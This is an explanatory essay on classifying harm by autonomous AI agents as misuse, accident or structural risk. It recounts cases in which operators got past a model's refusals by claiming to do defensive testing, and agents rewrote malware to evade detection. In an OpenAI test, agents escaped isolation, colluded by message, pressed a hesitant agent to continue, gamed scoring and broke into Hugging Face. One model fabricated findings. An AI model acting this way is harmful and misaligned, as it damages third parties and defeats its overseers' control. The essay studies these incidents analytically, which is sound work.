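# Misuse, accident or structural risk? Classifying harm done by autonomous AI agents

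## The three categories of AI risk and what an autonomous agent is

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them into three categories. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when a fraudster clones a voice to trick a bank customer. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Structural risk is the risk of harm that incentives, competition or other circumstances make likely, and that changing one actor's behaviour would not prevent. An example is rival armies each fielding an autonomous weapon before testing it properly, because each fears that the other will field one first.

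The categories date from the late 2010s, when most AI systems in use answered a query or labelled an image and then stopped. An autonomous agent is an AI system that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out many steps towards it with little or no human direction. If a malicious person sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it, the resulting harm arguably fits all three categories. It resembles misuse because somebody intended it, an accident because the system took steps that nobody specified, and structural risk because commercial pressure may have led the developer to release a poorly guarded system. The dispute over how to classify such harm is partly about words and partly about who should have prevented it.

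### From two categories to three

Misuse and accident are the older two of the three categories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defined malicious use as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

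Brundage and colleagues deliberately limited their work to malicious use and left unintended harm to AI safety researchers. They also excluded a third kind of threat, which they called real, important and urgent. It arises when actors without malice compete with one another, as in a "race to the bottom" on safety between groups seeking an advantage.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the field usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. By misuse they meant people using AI "in an unethical manner". The clearest case is use with malicious motives, but the definition is slightly broader than deliberate harm. By accidents they meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy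 then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. But the chain is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

To classify a harm, one can ask what would have had to be different for it to become unlikely. If the harm is seen as misuse, the answer is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. If it is seen as an accident, the answer is an engineer with more patience, competence or caution. Either way, changing one actor could cut the risk significantly. The structural perspective starts from situations where the risk would stay about the same whoever was in charge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving.

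Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. According to a prominent account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If this account is right, the harm fits neither of the older categories, misuse and accident, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

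The 2018 Uber crash is harder to classify because it first looked like a plain accident. One of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but these career and market pressures would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing the risk also required changing those pressures, which within one country usually means regulation and liability law.

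One engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might well have prevented that crash. But a single refusal would probably not have changed the chance that this team, or another under similar pressure, would eventually make a similar trade. The test's answer therefore depends on whether it is applied to one event or to a level of risk, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked about the level of risk.

They also described how AI could in turn affect its surroundings. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, states might fear losing that ability. Even defensively minded states would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, which could lead to a war that didn't involve any AI system.

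Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement misuse and accident, so the Uber crash can be an accident and also have structural causes. Later writers often treated structure as a third category, for risks that are neither misuse nor accidents. The idea of structural risk spread partly through explanatory posts such as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a collaboration with the researcher Jess Whittlestone that draws mostly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work. Krueger (2023) recommended that post as a primer but went much further, claiming in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

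### How later schemes redraw the lines

Three later schemes each include a category recognisable as misuse but differ on the others. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) named four sources of catastrophe and matched them to intentional, environmental/structural, accidental and internal causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Google DeepMind approaches severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe is a co-author. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The table approximately matches the categories in these schemes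 to the original three.

| Scheme | Closest to misuse | Closest to accident | Closest to structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use: people intentionally use AI to cause large-scale devastation | Organisational risks: accidents arising from complex AI and the organisations that build it. Rogue AIs: loss of control over systems more intelligent than humans | AI race: competition pushes actors to deploy unsafe AI |
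| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse: the user intentionally instructs the system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent | Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes: a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the system did not know would follow | Structural risks: harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented |
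| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use: using an AI system to cause harm intentionally | Malfunctions: the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended | Systemic risks: effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy |

The accident category has changed most. Amodei and colleagues counted unintended harm from poor design as an accident, whatever the system knew. Shah and colleagues split such harm into misalignment, where the system causes harm knowingly, and mistakes, where it does not. They give "knowingly" an unusually broad meaning. Behaviour is misaligned if the harm has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it could not put that factor into words. A lending system that marks down applicants because they belong to a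 minority group is therefore misaligned. An AI that jokes about death with a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it where the user was, because the reason for the harm lay outside the system. An agent running a power grid has also made a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without any information that the line needed maintenance.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "malfunction", which suggests that something broke, but unintended harm can occur without anything breaking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) keeps the older term, "accident", and notes that a system can carry out its assigned task effectively and still produce consequences its designers wanted to avoid. Whether harm is an accident therefore depends on what people intended.

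The structural category has changed too. The systemic risks that Bengio and colleagues examine in the 2026 edition are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. They treat the pressure on companies to put speed ahead of safety as an obstacle to managing risk, not as a category of risk. That pressure is close to what Brundage and colleagues had set aside. The term "systemic risk" can also cause confusion, because the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.

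Shah and colleagues stay closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but they turn the 2019 test into a requirement for belonging to a category. They ask whether changing one actor would have prevented the harm, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether it would have altered the level of risk. They also add AI systems to the list of things one might change, which in 2019 consisted of a malicious individual and an engineer.

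Their paper also gives a second definition of structural risk, in a fuller discussion that cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe. There, structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over so long a period that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract it. The two definitions can give different results for long-running agents. Suppose an agent that manages a company's accounts does unforeseen damage through thousands of small decisions over several months. That sequence is too long to count as a mistake, and the fuller definition would seem to make the damage structural. But a change to that one system's safety controls would probably have prevented the damage, in which case the definition in the table excludes it.

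Shah and colleagues state that their four areas overlap, leave gaps and are "not a categorization", and that many real scenarios will be mixtures. They divided the areas by which safeguards they expect to work, a claim that needs its own examination. In their example of a mixture, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of its own model, which combines misalignment with misuse. The roles are reversed when an operator recruits an agent for a crime.

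The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, moves further from the original three categories by sorting risks by their impacts into five areas. Three cover harms that are already occurring: crime and other misuse, the corruption of information, and damage to critical systems. The fourth, "social cognition and structural risks", covers slower effects in areas such as employment and education. The fifth covers catastrophes and threats to humanity's survival, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems. Sorting by impact helps a government decide what to deal with first, but it is less useful for determining who caused a given harm, since a criminal's agent that disabled a power station would seem to belong in at least two of the five areas.

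### Agents, operators, developers and deployers

Most current agents consist of a language model, which produces text, and software that turns some of that text into actions. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, such as searching the web or running a program. The software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or somebody stops the process. According to Bengio and colleagues, such a system can create files, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, among other things.

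Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how they describe the human's absence. Bengio and colleagues write of pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". The World Internet Conference specifies relatively little human intervention "during execution", which is more exact. A person may think hard about what the agent should achieve, write pages of instructions and choose its tools, and the system is still an autonomous agent if it then selects its own steps. Autonomy in this sense concerns the means. It does not imply that the system chose its own ends. (When Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of an "agent", they use the word as social scientists do, for any actor whose behaviour might change.)

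An agent has an operator, a developer and a deployer. The operator is the person or group that sets the agent's goal and starts it running; Shah and colleagues call this party the user. The developer is the organisation that trained the model the agent runs on. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model or agent to users. A company is both developer and deployer if it trains a model and sells access to an agent built on it. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model is only a deployer. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI system, which would include the start-up.

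An operator can also be the deployer, for example by downloading an open-weight model and building an agent around it at home. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it without the developer's oversight. The developer cannot recall the model, and Bengio and colleagues point out that its safeguards are easier to remove.

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that growing autonomy would make accidents worse. A system that only gives recommendations has limited power to do harm, while one that controls machinery directly can do harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee. Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about present-day agents in their discussion of malfunctions, where they say that autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes damage. They also discuss agents under malicious use,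 and report that an agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that would be useful to an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues also divide agents between two categories. They place the deliberate release of an uncontrolled agent under malicious use, and an agent's escape from its makers' control under rogue AIs.

These categories work when it is clear who did what. A fraudster who clones a voice is using software as an instrument, and when a self-driving car misreads the road, the system acts and nobody wants the result. An agent with a criminal operator is harder to classify. A malfunctioning system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, but an agent that breaks into a hospital's network on request has done what its user intended and, in all likelihood, what its developer did not. The original two categories assume that either a person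 or a system is acting. Here the operator chose the end and the agent chose the means, quite possibly without supervision.

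## Recorded attacks by AI agents, and who decided each step

Several attacks since 2025 show how operators and agents have divided the work. In each case one can ask what the operator decided, what the agent decided and what happened that neither was aiming for. Here, an agent "decides" when it selects one of several possible steps, whether or not it has a mind. Most of the evidence comes from companies that develop AI models or sell security services. These companies usually see only part of an operation, and they have products and reputations to protect.

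### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, also offers Claude Code, an agent for programming work that can run commands and edit files. In a threat report of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic labelled this operator GTG-2002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's designation for people and groups that it has observed abusing AI.)

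The criminal chose extortion as the goal and gave the agent standing instructions about preferred methods. Claude Code then did much of the work of breaking in. It also made choices that one might expect an extortionist to keep: it selected which data to take, used the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes meant to frighten each recipient. The criminal evidently handed over some of the most consequential decisions despite supervising closely. Anthropic later wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this operation.

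The criminal intended the theft and blackmail that Anthropic reported, so this is probably the easiest of the recorded cases to classify as misuse.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the source of the remark about humans in the loop, describes a larger operation with less supervision. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

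The operators had built software around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks and distributed them among several instances of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators also lied, claiming that they worked for genuine cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. This was plausible because security firms do break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and a single step of such a test can look just like a step of a real attack. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, but it was already under way by then.

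Anthropic's account is unusually specific about where people intervened. The table divides the campaign by stage.

| Stage | What the agent did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack, and what to tell the model about the work |
| Surveying targets | Mapped the systems of several organisations at once | Almost nothing further |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then prepared and tested ways to use them | Whether to move from surveying to attack |
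| Moving through a network | Worked out which stolen logins opened which systems | Whether to use the logins, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Which data to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently, to pass continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. Tactical work does not include choosing the targets or designing the software that ran the attack, and people did both. In a shorter web summary with the same title, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, and it applied the 80 to 90% figure to "the campaign" as a whole, which is a broader claim.

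The percentage measures activity and is a poor guide to who was in charge. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several per second. (The summary first said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) A two-minute approval may matter more than four hours of searching if the attack cannot continue without it. By that measure, the operators of GTG-1002 kept more control than the 2025 extortionist, who watched more closely but let the agent set the ransom.

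It is less clear how much control the approvals gave the operators. In one example from the full report, the agent worked for one to four hours on a break-in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In an example of data theft, the agent worked for two to six hours, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on a review at the end. By then the agent had chosen what to open, downloaded the results of its searches and created an account through which to return, though the operators could still choose what to take away.

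Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. This was a malfunction, but it probably helped the victims, since the operators had to check Claude's results and this slowed them down. Anthropic described the unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

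Outside researchers had doubts about the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that other users could not. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Anthropic partly agreed with Beaumont, reporting that the group relied overwhelmingly on widely available security tools. The report also lacked the technical traces, such as network addresses and malware samples, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruder and check the account. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its conclusion that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

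These objections apply more to the 80 to 90% figure than to the division of labour. Nobody outside Anthropic and the group can recalculate the percentage. But Google has since reported agents that did most of the steps of an intrusion with no human approvals, which makes it much easier to believe that an agent can do most of the steps while a person approves a few.

### Attacks with fewer approvals, and then none

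The arrangement spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic found the same arrangement among state services, criminals and lone individuals, and noted that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it.

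Anthropic linked one operator, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until they no longer did. In effect, a person decided that the software should stay undetected, and the agents decided how to change it each time. AI also ran much of the group's phishing, which used deceptive emails to gain access to accounts. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the AI's written instructions.

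The other case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Members of the collective also stole victims' access keys for AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the company supplying the model, those requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

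Criminals can conceal themselves by using a victim's computers as well as its account. ITPro described a case from Google in which a criminal took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and ran a team of attacking agents from it. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the mass attack took just six hours. The organisation had not agreed to host the agents.

Google's threat intelligence group made a stronger claim on 16 November 2026 in its report *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believed they had found the first cyberattack run by AI with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The system, which they named exploit_agent, combines several agents that monitor security updates for widely used software, infer which weakness each update repairs,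 and attack computers whose owners have not yet installed it.

People nevertheless made several decisions beforehand. Somebody built the system, chose its models and gave it access to them. The code had comments in Russian, including an instruction on where the user should enter the access keys. The stolen data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so the operator probably chose a type of victim too. The agents decided which weakness to use and how. exploit_agent had no step like the one in the GTG-1002 campaign, where a person had to approve the move from surveying to attack. Its operator may have learned only afterwards which organisations it had attacked.

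In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could study its own records of what the operators asked and what Claude did. For exploit_agent, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found an exposed server holding the attack system, other hacking tools and data stolen from victims. The stolen data shows that some intrusions succeeded. It does not by itself show that every stage ran unattended, because a person could have used the server's other tools by hand to search networks and break into accounts. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers getting in but leaves open what happened afterwards. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

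Some of exploit_agent's models ran on hardware the operator controlled, so the developers of those models had no record of what they did and no account to ban. Other parts of the system used the most advanced commercial models, whose developers might have seen fragments of the activity, but probably none saw all of it.

Google gave no example of exploit_agent doing damage its operator would have regretted. But the system was conspicuous and left investigators plenty of traces, which its operator seems to have accepted in exchange for speed.

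### The Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody ordered

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models developed by OpenAI, which was testing how well those models could attack software. OpenAI was therefore both the developer and the operator.

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks based on real weaknesses in popular software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an agent must attack a given piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It also meant to keep the agents off the internet and have them work separately. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution.

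Agents that were stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. They also reached the internet and searched for solutions instead of working them out, which led them to Hugging Face. Over several days they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. About 1,200 agents collaborated through the messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking.

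OpenAI later examined the agents' written reasoning and found doubts about whether the task permitted these actions. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, and that this was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky. It added, "Yet goal solution." Another wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and observed that the task concerned a different target. That agent paused, and a different agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of how agents could be manipulated by goals that other agents passed to them.

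The decisions here are hard to attribute to a single agent, because one agent prompted another to take a step that the second had questioned. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. OpenAI had given each agent a separate problem and had not assigned them a leader.

The intrusion also did nothing for the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed from a shortcut. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, which found that the agents had worked out a universal cheat within four hours. But the agents had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had obtained each answer. They spent days trying to get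 round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

OpenAI's decisions contributed to the intrusion, though it did not ask for it. The company found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Jackson and Ford count this among several missed chances to spot the activity. The independent inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as relevant, so what is known about the earlier weeks comes mainly from the company itself.

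Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had this kind of trouble. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

To Hugging Face, the intrusion looked much like a criminal one, because outsiders had entered its servers without permission and taken private data. It differed in what the operator had asked for, which Hugging Face could not observe.

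### A constructed case: the clinic's server

In the cases with malicious operators, the reported harm is mostly what the operator wanted, and the agents' known errors mostly hindered the operator. This limits the cases' use for the argument about categories. In the Hugging Face affair, by contrast, the agents' heavy activity made one of OpenAI's internal services unavailable in early July, before the intrusion. The outage was not part of any task, and there is no indication that any agent was aiming for it. An agent working for a criminal could cause the same kind of outage in a far more important service.

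Suppose an operator wants to steal a customer list from a company that runs computer systems for other businesses. The operator tells an agent to get the list and leaves it to work overnight. The agent gets into the company's network, finds that one server is hindering it and shuts that server down. A clinic depends on the server for its patient records, so the next morning its doctors cannot see which medicines their patients take, and one patient is harmed by being given the wrong medicine. The operator has the list, has never heard of the clinic and gains nothing from the patient's injury.

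The patient's injury is harm beyond the plan, meaning damage that the agent causes while pursuing the operator's goal and that the operator neither asked for nor foresaw. The operator decided on the theft, and the agent decided to shut down the server. Nobody decided to injure a patient, and the developer wanted neither the theft nor the shutdown.

Small changes to the facts could alter the classification. Under the scheme of Shah and colleagues, the case looks like misalignment if the agent had read a document listing the clinic as a user of the server, and like a mistake if it had no information about who used the server. The operator's instructions could matter too. An operator who told the agent to do whatever it took would be closer to having accepted the damage than one who told it to copy one file and touch nothing else, even if the agent took the same steps in both cases.

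### Trying the categories on the espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is a useful case on which to try the three categories, because Anthropic documented both the approvals and the work between them.

The campaign's purpose fits the category of misuse. A group deliberately used an AI system to steal secrets, chose the victims and lied to get the model's help. Anthropic banned the accounts to cut off the group's access, which is the sort of remedy the category suggests. But the campaign would also have been misuse if the operators had typed every command themselves, so the label does not reflect the hours in which the agent chose what to search, which logins to try and which data looked valuable. It also does not explain why a model trained to avoid harmful behaviour complied.

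Classing the campaign as an accident directs attention to that failure. Claude did not operate as Anthropic intended, though it worked fairly well for the operators. The finer categories of Shah and colleagues do not settle whether the harm was a mistake or misalignment. If the false story about defensive testing caused the harm, the cause lay outside the system, which suggests a mistake. Yet they reserve "mistake" for harm that follows directly from a short sequence of outputs, and this campaign involved thousands of requests, with sessions spread over several days. If the tasks contained enough clues for Claude to predict the harm, misalignment would be the better term, but Anthropic's report does not establish how much any one instance of the model could have worked out from the fragments it received. Neither term covers the people who wanted the secrets and approved the break-ins.

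Whether the structural category applies depends on whether one is classifying the event or the level of risk, as with the Uber crash. The category requires that changing one actor would not have prevented the harm. This campaign fails that requirement, because a better safeguard at Anthropic, or a refusal by the operators at one of their approval points, could have stopped it. The level of risk fits the category better, because removing GTG-1002 would probably have made little difference to the chance that someone would run such a campaign. The group used widely available tools, and within a year Anthropic was finding the same method among many unrelated attackers. That is a reason to look beyond the group when trying to prevent the next campaign, but a structural classification leaves out that a person read the agent's findings for a few minutes in this one and told it to go ahead.

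## The case for calling it misuse: the operator supplied the purpose

A malicious operator's whole campaign can be called misuse even if the agent made most of the decisions. An agent may try forty stolen logins, choosing each one itself, but it does so because its operator decided to steal somebody's files. On this view, the agent's choices are part of the operator's crime, much as a hired safe-breaker's choice of drill is part of a robbery that someone else planned.

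The argument is that the operator supplied the purpose and wanted the harm that followed, and that the agent would never have started without the operator. This fits a common definition of misuse, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", given by Anderljung and Hazell (2023) in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. The definition excludes accidents and incompetent use, but it doesn't limit how much of the work the AI system does. The paper also describes a "Misuse Chain" that runs from an actor with the necessary capabilities, through the harm, to society's response. A more autonomous agent gives that actor greater capabilities, but the chain still begins with the actor.

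The claim that nothing would have happened without the operator is the weakest part of the argument, because the same is true of the developer who trained the model. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gives an extreme example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). If a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit murder, nobody holds the doctor responsible for the victim's death. The operator differs from the developer in having wanted the theft.

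Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that talking about misuse focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain. With an autonomous agent, the operator may have taken only the first step. Anyone who argues from purpose therefore has to explain how an early decision can make someone responsible for what follows. Criminal lawyers have long needed such an explanation, because people have always committed crimes through others. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) calls the case of a criminal user "straightforward for legal purposes", since a user who merely orders an AI agent to commit a crime is still liable for it.

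### Committing a crime through someone else

Under the rule of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone deceived or incapable is treated as having committed it directly. In Michael, an English case of 1840, a mother gave poison to her baby's nurse and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but her own five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother had intended the poison to kill the baby, though she had not planned for the boy to give it. The law treated his act as hers, which made her guilty of murder.

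*11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to Australia's federal criminal code by the Attorney-General's Department, uses the case to explain the rule's two conditions. The defendant must have the state of mind that the offence requires, and must have procured, or intentionally brought about, conduct that would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it personally. A passenger who secretly spikes a driver's drinks has procured the driver's conduct, whereas one who openly plies the driver with alcohol has helped the driver commit an offence.

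The GTG-1002 espionage case fits this pattern closely, because the group's operators told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. If they had told a newly hired technician the same story, a court would very probably treat the technician as an innocent agent and the intrusion as the operators' own act.

The Australian code refers to the conduct of "another person", and an AI agent is not a person in law, but the rule does not seem to require the intermediary to be a person. An American text on criminal law, *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, says a perpetrator may act through an "innocent instrumentality" as well as through an innocent human being. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result by treating AI systems as "non-personal agents". They argue that existing law can already attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people, much as it attributes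 an employee's conduct to an employer. In their view, courts routinely infer or impute intent and have never treated it as a simple report of what went on in someone's mind.

The rule also covers longer chains. Krook imagines a user who gets an AI agent to organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires people online for the physical work. One buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage space or get tickets to a sporting event. Every errand is legal, and none of the workers knows about the other errands. Because each worker is an innocent agent, Krook concludes that "the chain of responsibility moves upwards", past the AI agent, which no court can convict, to the user.

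An agent that understood what it was doing was not deceived. The agent that wrote ransom notes for the extortionist of 2025 had little reason to mistake them for a defensive exercise. A human helper who understood that much would be a criminal too, and the instigator would be an accessory, whom English courts can punish as if he had committed the crime himself. The Attorney-General's Department says prosecutors need not prove the agent's innocence if they prove that the defendant procured the conduct.

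The operator is therefore liable in both cases, but the reasons are not equally good for classifying the harm. In the GTG-1002 case, the reason is the lie, which helps explain how the intrusion happened. In the extortionist's case, part of the reason is that only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be held legally responsible. This legal rule does not show that the agent's understanding made no difference to what happened.

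### When a later choice breaks the link

An agent that understood its work resembles a second wrongdoer, whose own decision might come between the operator and the harm. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening act, meaning a later choice by someone else that may cut the link between the first actor and the harm. The best-known test comes from *Causation in the Law*, by Honoré and H.L.A. Hart. Under it, an intervening act normally relieves the first actor of responsibility if the act is "free, deliberate, and informed", the second person intends to exploit the situation that the first created, and the two are not acting in concert.

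The House of Lords endorsed this test in Kennedy (No 2). *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, examines the case in detail. The defendant had supplied a drug to an addict, who injected himself and died. The judges treated the injection as the addict's own informed decision, so the supplier had not caused it.

Honoré defends such a rule by considering credit as well as blame. A student who passes an exam may owe the result to parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If all of them had caused it equally, the success would not belong particularly to the student. Honoré argues that limiting what we attribute to each person fosters a sense of personal identity.

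A deceived agent does not break the causal link on this test, because its choice is not informed. Honoré also notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people naturally say that someone who deceives or coerces another person caused that person's act.

An agent that understood what it was doing comes closer to breaking the link between the operator and the harm. Its choice may be deliberate and informed in the thin sense that it compared several options and had the relevant facts. It is harder to say whether the choice is free, because the developer trained the agent to follow instructions. That may not matter, because an agent that carries out its operator's instructions is acting in concert with the operator. The link would be more likely to break if the agent took up a project of its own. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although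 nobody had asked it to and its task did not require it. If a thief's agent did the same on a victim's servers, the thief could fairly say that the mining was not part of the theft.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that Hart and Honoré's test fits the courts' decisions badly. For example, when a police officer fires at a gunman who is using a hostage as a shield and kills the hostage, the gunman remains responsible, even though the officer fired deliberately and may be liable for negligence. The article argues instead for an approach taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the more a later act could be expected, the less likely it is to break the causal link. Feinberg also compared the first act to pulling a trigger. If a slight, commonplace stimulus sets off the second person's act, most of the explanation lies in that person's own character. If the stimulus has to be very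 strong, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it.

With AI agents, these two ideas support different conclusions. An agent that does whatever its operator asks is predictable, which ties the harm to the operator. But its obedience also means that the operator had to do very little to cause the harm, so much of the explanation lies in how the developer built the agent. GTG-1002 had to do more, using a false identity and specially written software. The article holds that someone who consciously exploits another's weakness stays responsible however easy it was. That seems right about the operator's blame, but the developer is still part of the explanation. The hostage case shows that more than one person can be responsible for the same death.

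### Hallevy's three models and the clinic

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models for crimes that AI systems commit. One of them, perpetration-via-another, extends innocent agency to software. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) illustrates this model with a dog whose owner orders it to attack somebody. The owner is the criminal, and with an AI system the user or programmer takes the owner's place. In the clinic case, this model makes the operator the perpetrator of the theft. It fits the patient's injury much less well, because the operator never ordered the agent to hurt anyone or even to shut down the server.

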